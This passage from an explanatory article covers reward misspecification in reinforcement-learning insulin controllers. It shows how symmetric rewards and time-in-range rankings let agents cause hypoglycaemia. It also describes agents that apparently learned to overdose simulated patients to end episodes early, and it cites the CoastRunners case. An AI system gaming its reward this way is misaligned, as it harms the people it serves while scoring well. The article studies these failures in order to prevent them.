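# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning for blood glucose control

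## Blood glucose, insulin and the reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward is a number calculated after every action by a reward function, a rule that the designer writes in advance. If the reward function leaves out or undervalues something the designer cares about, the agent can learn behaviour that nobody wanted. Computer scientists call this fault reward misspecification. For example, researchers can use simulated patients to train agents to dose insulin for type 1 diabetes, and a reward function that gives too little weight to low blood glucose can teach an agent to give dangerous amounts of insulin.

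Glucose is the sugar that blood carries to the body's cells. Insulin, a hormone from the beta cells of the pancreas, lowers blood glucose by moving glucose into cells and promoting its storage. Glucagon, from the neighbouring alpha cells, raises blood glucose by making the liver release stored glucose. In type 1 diabetes the immune system destroys the beta cells, so a person has to take insulin for life. Daly (2025) explains in *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* that the glucagon response to falling glucose is often weak or absent as well. This makes it harder for the person to recover from too large a dose of insulin.

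### Why a dose acts late and cannot be taken back

Injected or pumped insulin enters the tissue under the skin and passes slowly from there into the blood. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, report that the rapid-acting insulins used in pumps start to work after 10 to 15 minutes and have their peak effect after one to two hours. Estimates of how long the effect lasts vary more. *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, gives three to five hours, while *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* gives up to eight. Even the fastest of the newer formulations takes 40 to 45 minutes to reach its peak concentration, according to *Nano-Amounts of Glucagon Premixed With Fast-Acting Insulin Lispro*. Glucose readings are also delayed, because a continuous glucose sensor samples the fluid between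 cells, where glucose lags behind blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes.

These delays make it easy to overdose. Suppose glucose climbs after lunch and a controller gives a dose of insulin. Twenty minutes later glucose is still climbing, so the controller gives another. Two hours later, both doses are working, and the meal they were meant to cover may have left the gut. According to *Glucagon enhances subcutaneous insulin absorption*, aggressive dosing against the early rise makes late lows after meals more frequent and more severe.

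The controller also cannot undo the mistake, because the pump cannot remove insulin. In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) restrict the pump rate to values between zero and the pump's maximum. Once the rate is zero, insulin leaves only as fast as the body clears it. With the population-average values in their model, insulin in the blood halves about every seven and a half minutes. Its action on glucose takes about 28 minutes to halve, even after the blood level has settled. The delay is longer in practice because their model delivers insulin directly into the blood, while a real dose also leaves a deposit under the skin that keeps draining after the pump stops.

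When glucose falls, an insulin-only pump can only stop delivering insulin, and Daly notes that this is often too slow. The person then has to eat sugar, or someone else has to give them glucagon. Engineers have built dual-hormone systems that also pump glucagon, and in one trial Daly describes, one cut children's overnight hypoglycaemia from 3.1 per cent to zero. But these systems need two pumps, glucagon degrades in solution, and the systems are still in trials.

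### The unequal harm of low and high glucose

The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) divides hypoglycaemia, or blood glucose that is too low, into three levels. Level 1 runs from 54 up to 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and its symptoms include shaking, sweating and hunger. At level 2, below 54 mg/dL, the brain begins to run short of fuel and the person needs treatment at once. Level 3 has no glucose threshold. It covers any episode in which the person needs someone else's help to recover, and it can progress to seizure, coma or death. Hypoglycaemia can reach any of these levels within hours of an insulin dose.

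Hyperglycaemia, usually defined as a glucose reading above 180 mg/dL, mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and trials of tight glucose control have shown that lowering glucose prevents much of this damage. An afternoon at 40 mg/dL may be fatal, whereas one at 220 mg/dL does little harm by itself.

Diabetic ketoacidosis is an exception. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and the blood turns acidic. The condition develops over hours to days and can kill. The American Diabetes Association cites recent rates as high as 44.5 to 82.6 hyperglycaemic crises per 1,000 person-years in type 1 diabetes. An agent trained only to avoid lows could do so by never giving insulin, but its patients would die. The reward therefore has to balance the risks of low and high glucose, and several research groups do this with a glycaemic risk function, which turns each glucose value into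 a risk score.

### Time in range

The most common summary of glucose control is time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association recommends more than 70 per cent for many adults. The measure is easy to read off a sensor and explain to a patient. However, it does not show whether glucose outside the range was too high or too low, or by how much, so readings of 40, 65, 190 and 400 mg/dL all count the same.

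Two people can spend the same share of the day in range and face very different risks. If both are in range 76 per cent of the time, one who spends the remaining 24 per cent (nearly six hours) between 181 and 250 mg/dL meets the American Diabetes Association's goals for time outside the range, while one who spends it below 54 mg/dL is in danger of dying. The association therefore sets separate limits for lows: less than 4 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL (about 58 minutes a day) and less than 1 per cent below 54 mg/dL (about 14 minutes).

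A composite score can include some of the missing information. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores controllers with 50 per cent of the weight on time in range, 35 per cent on hypoglycaemia and 15 per cent on variability. Using the ordinary range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the first person gets 73 points before variability is counted and the second gets 38. But a minute at 69 mg/dL lowers the score as much as a minute at 40, and once a person spends 15 per cent of the time below 70, further lows don't lower the hypoglycaemia part any more.

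### Closed-loop control and simulated patients

In closed-loop control, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and sets the insulin pump. Most systems on sale are hybrids, which adjust the background flow of insulin automatically but still need the user to announce meals. They are now ordinary treatment, and the American Diabetes Association's standards for 2026 no longer recommend any treatment prerequisites for starting one, as the American College of Physicians reported in *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025).

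The algorithms in these products mostly belong to two older families. A proportional-integral-derivative controller reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is moving. A model predictive controller uses equations to forecast glucose and picks the dose with the best forecast. Reinforcement learning appeals to researchers because the agent can discover patterns that nobody programmed, such as a patient's usual mealtimes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported an early success in simulated patients. Over 2.1 million simulated hours, patients spent a total of 6 days in hypoglycaemia under the agent, compared with 4,610 days under the baseline algorithms. Six years later, Al-Dhaleai and colleagues still list safety validation and the lack of long-term clinical evidence among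 the barriers to using learned controllers in people.

An untrained agent chooses doses more or less at random, so it can't be trained on a person. Some groups use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from records of past treatment, but most use a simulator. The standard simulator, UVA/Padova, comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its equations model glucose and insulin through the stomach, gut, liver and blood, and it also simulates the errors of real sensors and pumps. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop algorithms, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The full version has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

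Academic work has mostly used a much smaller group. Simglucose, a free version of the simulator, has 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa, 2022) traces them to the academic edition of the 2008 release. It also cites a count of 23 earlier studies on simulated patients, of which only three used more than 30 patients and ten used one. This is partly because training is slow. In the 2022 study, training an agent for a single patient took seven to ten days. The same 30 patients are still in use. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, describes tests on 20 of them.

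The age of the free virtual patients may matter for safety. The 2008 release underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, and in 2013 its developers strengthened the effect of insulin at low glucose and added glucagon to the model. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes a 2017 release that added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. An agent trained on the 2008 equations may therefore encounter fewer or milder lows than the same doses would cause in a person.

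The main alternative is the Hovorka model, another set of equations for glucose and insulin in type 1 diabetes. *Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) uses it to check whether a controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Some simulators combine the two models. The one in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds Hovorka's equations for insulin secretion to UVA/Padova so that it can also represent type 2 diabetes, in which the pancreas still makes some insulin.

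### One dosing step

Fox and colleagues let their agent act every five minutes. At each step the simulated patient is in a state, which is everything that determines what happens next. In UVA/Padova the state is 13 numbers, including quantities no sensor could read. The agent gets only an observation, which in this study is the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses. It uses this to choose an action, here an amount of insulin that may be zero. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from an observation, and training changes it. After each action, the simulator moves the patient forward five minutes, and the reward function turns the result into a number.

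An episode is a run of such steps that ends at a time limit or when glucose reaches a value that few people would survive. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), an episode lasts 48 simulated hours unless glucose drops below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, and the agent receives a penalty of 10,000 points if the episode ends early.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards with later ones weighted down:

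$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Meals and sensor errors vary at random, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest average return.

The discount factor determines how much a delayed low counts against the dose that caused it. Viroonluecha and colleagues settled on a reward of 1 for time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, 0 outside it, and −100 if glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000. Suppose an agent with that reward and a five-minute step gives too much insulin when glucose is at 200 mg/dL. For the first half hour the dose changes almost nothing, and the agent earns 0 whether it dosed well or badly. Glucose then comes into range, and the agent earns a point per step. Three hours after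 the dose, or 36 steps, glucose drops below 70 and the agent stops earning points. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value that Fox and colleagues used, a point lost at that step has a weight of 0.70 in the return for the original dose. At 0.9 the weight would be 0.02, and the agent would have almost no reason to avoid the low.

Viroonluecha and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.999 because insulin acts late. They also had the agent observe and act less often. For simulated adults the interval was 45 minutes, because a dose took roughly that long to show an effect.

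### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the agent trains on. A difference between them can be harmless. If the proxy is ten times the true reward, for example, the same policies are optimal under both. Misspecification is a difference that can lead to a worse policy, and reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

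The standard example of reward misspecification is a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described how they had trained an agent on the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. They wanted the agent to win races, but it found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20 per cent higher than human players on average without finishing the course.

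The true reward for insulin dosing would be something like the patient's lifetime health, which no simulator can compute every five minutes. Every reward function in this field, including time in range and the risk formulas, is therefore a proxy. A proxy becomes dangerous when it ranks one policy above another even though the first causes more episodes of severe hypoglycemia and has no offsetting benefit for the patient.

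## How a reward that treats high and low glucose alike causes hypoglycaemia

Many reward functions for insulin dosing are symmetric, meaning they score low and high glucose the same way. Some subtract points for distance from a target in either direction. Others give a point for each reading in range and nothing for any other reading. *GUIDE* (2026) describes reward design for type 1 diabetes as specific to each framework, with no generally accepted formula. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025) compares several earlier schemes and ends with one that differs from all of them.

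Symmetric rewards are still in use. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, a January 2026 paper based on records from six patients, uses one. Between 80 and 180 mg/dL, the agent loses at most 0.25 points for distance from 120. Outside that range it loses 10 points, whether glucose is 40 or 200. The researchers also cap the insulin rate to prevent overdoses.

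### A worked example

Suppose a patient's glucose readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL. The spread comes from meals, miscounted carbohydrates and sensor errors. The agent controls only the mean, which it lowers by giving more insulin. Readings below 72 mg/dL count as low and readings above 180 mg/dL count as high.

Take first a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a target of 108 mg/dL. If $G$ is a glucose reading and $\mu$ is the mean, the average penalty is

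$$E[(G-108)^2] = (\mu-108)^2 + 30^2$$

The second term is 900 whatever the agent does, so the penalty is smallest when the mean is exactly 108 mg/dL. At that mean, 11.5 per cent of readings are low and 0.8 per cent are high. The target is 36 mg/dL above the low threshold and 72 mg/dL below the high one, but neither threshold appears in the formula. A reading of 48 mg/dL, which is level 2 hypoglycaemia, therefore gets the same 3,600-point penalty as a reading of 168 mg/dL, which is in range.

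Another reward gives the agent 1 point for each reading between 72 and 180 and nothing otherwise. Raising the mean slightly moves some readings into range across the lower edge and others out across the upper edge, so the agent gains as long as more readings lie close to the lower edge than to the upper one. The two effects cancel when the mean is 126, halfway between the edges, with 3.6 per cent of readings below the range and 3.6 per cent above it. This reward is safer than squared error only because the middle of the range is higher than the target. The agent would still accept an extra minute of low glucose to avoid slightly more than a minute of high glucose.

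A mean of 140 would leave 1.2 per cent of readings low and 9.1 per cent high. To make the agent choose it, the designer has to make lows cost more. If a high reading costs 1 point and a low reading costs $w$ points, the best mean is

$$\mu = 126 + \frac{30^2}{180-72}\ln w \approx 126 + 8.3\ln w$$

This gives 140 when $w$ is about 5.4.

| Reward in the worked example | Best mean (mg/dL) | Below 72 (%) | In range (%) | Above 180 (%) |
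|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared distance from 108 | 108 | 11.5 | 87.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 point in range, 0 outside | 126 | 3.6 | 92.8 | 3.6 |
| Lows cost 5.4 times as much as highs | 140 | 1.2 | 89.7 | 9.1 |

Published weights vary widely. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) subtracts 3 points for time below 70 mg/dL, 2 for time above 250 and 1 for time between 180 and 250. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights the penalty for low glucose ten times as heavily as the penalty for high glucose in type 1 diabetes, and reverses the weights in type 2. In the worked example, a low-glucose weight of 3 would put mean glucose at 135 mg/dL, and a weight of 10 would put it at 145 mg/dL.

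Controllers that plan with a model of the patient show the same shift. In the simulations of *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017), a symmetric cost function led to some minor hypoglycaemia. When the researchers doubled or quadrupled the penalty for predicted glucose below the target, the hypoglycaemia disappeared and glucose rose. They chose to double the penalty because quadrupling it caused more hyperglycaemia.

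### The Tromsø comparison

In the most direct test in reinforcement learning, *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, Tejedor and Myhre (2020) trained agents on nine reward functions and kept everything else the same. They used one simulated patient, the original one from the Hovorka model, and one learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update.

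The patient ate four meals a day, averaging 40, 80, 60 and 30 grams of carbohydrate. Each meal could be up to 20 grams larger or smaller and half an hour early or late. A calculator set the insulin dose for each meal at one unit per 30 grams, using a carbohydrate estimate that could be wrong by up to 30 per cent either way. If the patient overestimated an 80-gram lunch by 30 per cent, the dose would be 3.5 units instead of 2.7.

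The agent could compensate only by changing the basal rate, the background flow of insulin. *In-Silico Evaluation of Glucose Regulation Using Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Myhre, Tejedor and colleagues, 2020) describes what appears to be the same setup and reports identical results for standard treatment. In that paper, the agent chose a new basal rate every 30 minutes, from zero up to twice the patient's best fixed rate.

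Five of the nine rewards were symmetric:

- The absolute reward subtracts the distance from 108 mg/dL. The paper prints it without its minus sign, which would pay the agent for moving away from the target, but the agent's results rule out training on that version.
- The squared reward subtracts the square of that distance.
- The Gaussian reward follows a bell curve with its peak at 108.
- The binary reward is 1 between 72 and 180 and 0 elsewhere.
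- The tight binary reward is 1 between 98 and 118 and 0 elsewhere.

Tejedor and Myhre classed the other four as asymmetric. The one they designed for type 1 diabetes, listed below as asymmetric, gives 1 point at 108 mg/dL, falls to 0 at 72 and at 180, and stays at 0 above 180. Below 72 it drops to about −54 at 65 and −100 at 54 or lower. A tight version starts to subtract points at 90 instead of 72. The risk reward uses Clarke and Kovatchev's glycaemic risk function.

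The Hovorka reward penalises the squared difference between glucose and a moving target. When glucose is high, the target falls linearly, so the agent incurs little penalty as long as glucose falls at that rate. When glucose is low, the target rises exponentially.

After 100 rounds of training, each agent was tested on the same 100 simulated 36-hour runs, as was standard treatment with a fixed basal rate and the same meal calculator. The table lists the average results in order of time in range.

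| Reward or treatment | Time in range (%) | Below 72 mg/dL (%) | Above 180 mg/dL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 89.81 | 4.13 | 6.06 |
| Hovorka | 88.95 | 0.00 | 11.05 |
| Asymmetric | 88.10 | 0.54 | 11.36 |
| Binary | 86.92 | 6.68 | 6.40 |
| Risk | 86.60 | 3.75 | 9.65 |
| Absolute | 86.45 | 4.50 | 9.06 |
| Tight binary | 85.03 | 0.55 | 14.41 |
| Gaussian | 84.39 | 6.15 | 9.46 |
| Tight asymmetric | 83.57 | 0.00 | 16.43 |
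| Standard treatment | 83.45 | 2.42 | 14.13 |

Four of the five symmetric rewards produced more hypoglycaemia than standard treatment. In a 36-hour run, the patient spent an average of 89 minutes below 72 mg/dL under the squared reward, 52 minutes under standard treatment and 12 minutes under the asymmetric reward. Under the same four symmetric rewards, glucose was also low for more than 4 per cent of the time, the American Diabetes Association's limit for time below 70 mg/dL.

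Three of the four asymmetric rewards nearly or completely eliminated lows. One of them, the tight asymmetric reward, also produced the most hyperglycaemia in the table, and its time in range was no better than standard treatment's. The agent trained with the Hovorka reward had no lows in any of the 100 runs, yet its time in range was less than one percentage point below the best.

*Evaluating Reward Functions for Blood Glucose Control Using Reinforcement Learning*, a conference abstract by Tejedor Hernandez on the same line of work, concludes that including knowledge of diabetes in the reward can both prevent lows and increase time in range. His example compares a Gaussian reward with an asymmetric one. The table supports his conclusion for that pair, but not when the asymmetric reward is compared with squared error.

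In a study by Myhre and colleagues, the agent held glucose slightly above the target of 108 in the hours before breakfast and again on the second morning. This helped prevent the low that often followed the second meal under standard treatment. The worked example predicts that an agent with an asymmetric reward will hold glucose above target, but the study used both a Gaussian and an asymmetric reward and does not specify which one this agent trained on.

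### Results that the worked example does not predict

Symmetry explains only part of the differences in the table. In the worked example, the tight binary reward and squared error lead to the same mean because both are centred on 108, but in the experiment the tight binary reward led to 0.55 per cent hypoglycaemia and squared error to 4.13 per cent. The plain binary reward is safer than squared error in the worked example, but in the experiment its agent had the most hypoglycaemia of all, at 6.68 per cent.

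The binary agent had probably not finished learning, which would partly explain its results. Its reward was time in range itself, so a fully trained agent should have had the best time in range in the table, or very close to it, but three agents with other rewards did better. The binary reward is hard to learn from because it is flat on both sides of each edge of the target range. It doesn't fall as glucose approaches an edge from inside the range, or rise as glucose moves back towards the range from outside.

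*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (Beolet, Adenis and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in agents trained on records from 100 users of a commercial closed-loop system. With a binary reward, the agents sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. The flat reward led to high glucose in this study and low glucose in the Tromsø work. Flatness cannot be the only cause, because the tight binary reward is also flat.

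Meals may explain some of the difference between the tight binary and squared rewards. Glucose after a meal can rise much further above 108 than it can fall below it. Squared error gives a penalty of 20,164 for a peak of 250 and 4,624 for a low of 40, so the agent gains a great deal by cutting peaks even if a low follows. The tight binary reward is 0 at both 250 and 130, and the agent gains nothing from lowering a peak until glucose reaches 118. But the Gaussian reward is also very small at high glucose, unless its bell is very wide, and the Gaussian agent still spent 6.15 per cent of the time low. None of these explanations fits all five symmetric rewards.

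The risk reward is the other exception. Its agent caused more hypoglycaemia than standard treatment (3.75 per cent against 2.42), perhaps because the formula assigns nearly the same risk to 70 mg/dL as to 180. However, Fox and colleagues found that Magni's risk function led to less hypoglycaemia than rewards based on time in range or distance from a target, though they did not publish figures for the comparison.

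The glucose level at which the reward peaks also matters. Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, summarise their earlier tests of four reward functions on simulated patients with noisy sensors. The agents avoided hypoglycaemia but caused marked hyperglycaemia, and the best reward kept glucose in range 68 per cent of the time. Three of the four formulas, as printed, peak between 135 and 141 mg/dL, although the text puts the peaks around 120. An agent that aims for 140 has a wide margin above the low threshold even if its reward is symmetric. The researchers point to sensor noise and training on a single day, so the higher peak is only one possible cause of these results.

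In the worked example, fewer lows always mean more highs because the spread is fixed. A real controller can also reduce the spread. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, from October 2026, added penalties for variance and for the worst predicted outcomes to a controller that had planned only for the average outcome. In simulated patients, this reduced time below range from 6.1 to 3.8 per cent, raised time in range by 2.8 percentage points and made glucose vary less.

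### Ranking by time in range

Tejedor and Myhre's table shows that a designer who never uses time in range as a reward can still pick the more dangerous policy by using it to choose among trained agents. The squared-error agent had the most time in range of the nine. In each 36-hour run, it kept the patient in range 37 minutes longer than the asymmetric agent did, with nearly two hours less above 180 and about an hour and a quarter more below 72. That trade is worthwhile only if a minute of low glucose is less than about one and a half times as bad as a minute of high glucose.

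The comparison with standard treatment is closer. The squared-error agent removed almost five minutes of high glucose for every minute of low glucose that it added. It would be the better treatment if a minute of low glucose counted as three times as bad as a minute of high glucose, but the worse one if it counted as ten times as bad. The paper does not report time below 54 mg/dL, which would help to show which treatment is better. On the paper's combined risk index for highs and lows, where lower is better, the squared-error agent scored 5.91, standard treatment 5.50 and the asymmetric agent 4.81.

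The same conflict can arise with a single meal. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares possible insulin doses for one. One dose kept glucose in range 53.3 per cent of the time and another 58.3 per cent, but the second caused more hypoglycaemia. The paper's reward subtracts 1.5 points for a reading between 30 and 70 mg/dL and 0.8 for one between 180 and 300. Under this reward, the second dose scored slightly lower, at −0.112 against −0.107 for the first.

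Some researchers choose rewards by time in range. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares four reward schemes on this measure alone, with scores of 75, 88, 86 and 93 per cent. The highest-scoring scheme penalises glucose just below 70 mg/dL slightly more than glucose just above 180 mg/dL, but the scores do not show whether it also caused the fewest lows.

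Averages over many patients can also hide how much hypoglycaemia the worst-affected patient has. Myhre and colleagues trained a separate TRPO agent for each of 100 virtual patients and compared the agents with a model predictive controller. Patients spent more time in range under the agents, 88.72 per cent against 79.25, but also more time in hypoglycaemia, 0.50 per cent against 0.003. An average of 0.50 per cent is well within clinical limits, but the worst-affected patient spent 5.01 per cent of the time low under the agents, or 72 minutes a day, compared with 0.15 per cent under the controller. The comparison of time in range favoured the agents because many of the virtual patients started with poor insulin settings that only the agents could learn to correct.

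### One patient and one algorithm

The Tromsø comparison is good evidence that the reward can change how much hypoglycaemia a trained agent causes, but weaker evidence for the exact order of the nine rewards. The 100 test runs vary the meals but all use the same patient, and Tejedor and Myhre do not report retraining any agent from a different random start. Under the squared reward, time below 72 had a standard deviation of 5.12 percentage points across runs. Over 100 runs, that leaves an uncertainty of only about half a point in the average, so the variation in meals is unlikely to account for the gap between 4.13 and 0.54 per cent. The gap between the risk reward and standard treatment is much less certain, and larger meal doses (25 g/U) made standard treatment worse than all nine agents.

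Later work on the same simulated patient shows that hypoglycaemia also depends partly on the algorithm. In *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose*, Tejedor, Hjerde and colleagues (2023) trained eight versions of deep Q-learning, a family of algorithms that estimate the return for each available dose and choose the dose with the highest. All eight used the same symmetric reward, a bell curve around 108 with a penalty of 1,000 points for any reading outside 70 to 180. For each version, they averaged the glucose curves from 100 runs and measured the share of time the average curve spent below 70. Averaging hides lows that occur in only a few runs, but the share still ranged from zero for five of the versions to 6.25 per cent for the worst.

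The agents in that experiment could choose between three basal rates. A second experiment added two intermediate rates and used larger training batches, but kept the same reward. Time below range rose from zero to 5.83 per cent for the version that had the best time in range in the first experiment, and fell from 6.25 per cent to zero for the version that had the most hypoglycaemia.

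## How an agent learns to overdose in order to end the episode

A designer who wants to penalise low glucose more than high glucose can use a glycaemic risk function and set the reward to minus the risk. The risk is zero at one ideal glucose value and positive everywhere else, so the reward is negative at almost every step and never positive. If the episode also ends when glucose gets too low, the agent can avoid further negative rewards by giving an insulin overdose.

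This works because the return adds up rewards only until the last step. Steps after the patient's death count as zero, which is the best score any step can earn. A large dose of insulin is the quickest way to end an episode and can do so in about an hour. Withholding insulin is slower, and one of the free virtual patients stays below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without any.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If every reward is negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever it can. If no reward is negative, it avoids such actions as long as some alternative is worth more than zero.

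### When ending the episode pays

Suppose the agent can keep the patient alive indefinitely at an average risk of $\rho$ per step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the return is

$$-\rho - \gamma\rho - \gamma^2\rho - \dots = -\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

If the agent instead ends the episode after $n$ steps, it loses only the risk on the way down. Writing $\rho_k$ for the risk at step $k$, ending the episode pays when

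$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\rho_k < \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

In the first tests by Viroonluecha and colleagues, each step lasted three minutes, the discount factor was 0.999, and the episode ended when glucose went below 70 or above 350 mg/dL. One of their two rewards was minus the Clarke risk, which is 7.8 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL. If glucose starts in range and drops below 70 within an hour, the agent loses at most 20 × 7.8, or about 155 points. If the episode continues indefinitely, it loses 1,000 times the average risk. Before any penalty for ending the episode, the agent therefore does better by ending it unless the average risk stays under about 0.16, which requires glucose to remain between roughly 105 and 120 mg/dL indefinitely. Holding a patient at a steady 140 mg/dL, which is excellent control, would lose the agent about 1,700 points.

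The incentive is weaker in the study by Fox and colleagues. The reward was the negative of the Magni risk, the discount factor was 0.99, and the episode ended only if glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 1,000. The Magni risk rises steeply as glucose falls, from about 22 at 70 mg/dL to about 360 at 10. If glucose falls in a straight line from 140 to 10 mg/dL in an hour, the penalties over the 12 steps total about 830 points, or 750 after discounting.

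The penalty for surviving is 100 times the average risk. At a risk of 6.5, the median that their agents reached after full training, the penalty is 650 points, slightly less than the penalty for dying. At a risk of 50, equivalent to a steady 400 mg/dL, it is 5,000 points. Dying is therefore the better option mainly for an agent that still controls glucose badly, as every agent does early in training. A slower fall in glucose makes dying less advantageous, since the agent would lose about 1,200 points over two hours on the way down.

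The discount factor explains much of the difference between the two studies. With a constant loss per step, discounted future losses add up to 1,000 steps' worth (50 hours) in the first study and 100 steps' worth (a little over eight hours) in the second. A high discount factor lets an agent learn from delayed lows, but it also increases the losses the agent can avoid by ending the episode.

### Episodes that lasted an hour

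Viroonluecha and colleagues reported that an agent with the risk-based reward learned to give more insulin so that it would stop receiving negative rewards. To find a better design, they compared this reward with a simple one that gives 1 point for every step with glucose between 70 and 350 mg/dL. They trained agents on one virtual child, one adolescent and one adult, using two common learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The table gives the results for agents that received only the latest glucose reading.

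| Patient and algorithm | Simple reward: minutes survived | Simple reward: in range (%) | Risk reward: minutes survived | Risk reward: in range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, PPO | 234 | 55 | 43 | 93 |
| Adolescent, PPO | 618 | 51 | 59 | 94 |
| Adult, PPO | 556 | 42 | 64 | 95 |
| Child, SAC | 39 | 92 | 36 | 92 |
| Adolescent, SAC | 124 | 98 | 54 | 94 |
| Adult, SAC | 88 | 96 | 59 | 95 |

The researchers also trained agents that saw the past hour of readings, but this made little difference. Across both versions, agents trained on the risk reward ended the episode after 36 to 67 minutes on average and scored 92 to 95 per cent in range.

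That percentage is high only because the episode stops at the first low reading. A 60-minute episode has 20 readings. If the first 19 are in range and the last is below 70, time in range is 19/20, or 95 per cent. However large the overdose, the episode includes at most one hypoglycaemic reading, and the simulation ends before the hours in which the rest of the insulin would act. The PPO agent that drove the adolescent's glucose below 70 within an hour has a higher time in range than the one that kept the episode going for ten hours.

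The PPO results are the best evidence here that agents learned to end episodes early. With the same algorithm, patients and stopping limits, episodes lasted five to ten times as long under the simple reward as under the risk reward. Episode length also varied very little under the risk reward. For the adolescent whose agent received an hour of readings, episodes averaged exactly 60 minutes with no measurable variation, as one would expect if the agent gave a large dose at the start regardless of the readings.

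Two features of the tests weaken the case. The risk reward already included a penalty for ending the episode, but the paper does not give its size. By the calculation above, an agent that could survive at an average Clarke risk of 5 would need a penalty of about 5,000 points to make survival worthwhile, so a few hundred points would have been too few. The two rewards also differ in more than their sign. The risk reward encourages the agent to bring glucose towards 112 mg/dL, fairly close to the limit of 70, while the simple reward is the same at 340 as at 112. An agent trying to survive would therefore be more likely to let glucose fall below 70 under the risk reward.

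The SAC results raise a further doubt, because these agents also failed early under the simple reward. Ending an episode early could only reduce their total reward, yet their patients lasted between 39 minutes and a little over two hours, and nearly all the episodes ended with low glucose. These agents had failed to learn the behavior that their reward favored. Viroonluecha and colleagues point to insulin's delay, noisy readings and meals that the agent could not predict. Large doses ended the episode before the agent could learn from them, and with small doses the next meal could end it instead. Episodes were still shorter under the risk reward in all six comparisons between SAC agents, but an early overdose alone does not prove that an agent learned to overdose in order to end the episode.

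### A penalty for ending early

Fox and colleagues recognised the problem before training and subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose left the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. They tested this on six virtual patients, some easy to control and some hard. Catastrophic failure, which they defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL, ended 4.2 per cent of runs without the penalty and 0.2 per cent with it.

This is a clear improvement, but removing an incentive to die may not account for all of it. The penalty also makes an accidental death reduce the agent's total reward far more, so even an agent that gained nothing by ending the episode would learn caution. The modest failure rate without the penalty fits the earlier calculation, in which a well-trained agent has little to gain from dying. However, the researchers usually discarded any version of an agent that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in a validation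 run, which would also remove most agents that had learned to overdose.

Training was unreliable even with the penalty. When Fox and colleagues skipped this selection and used the last version of each agent, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure.

Fixed penalties are still used. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) combines a risk-based reward with a 15,000-point penalty for a predicted glucose value of 39 mg/dL or lower.

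### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer can also remove the incentive by adding the same number to every reward, so that an ordinary step earns points. When Fox and colleagues adapted agents trained on one patient to other patients, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to each reward. A step's reward was then positive as long as glucose stayed between about 33 and 623 mg/dL.

In many reinforcement learning problems, adding a constant changes nothing. If every episode lasts exactly $T$ steps, a constant $c$ adds the same amount to the return of every policy, and their ranking stays the same. When a policy can end the episode after $n$ steps, the amount depends on $n$:

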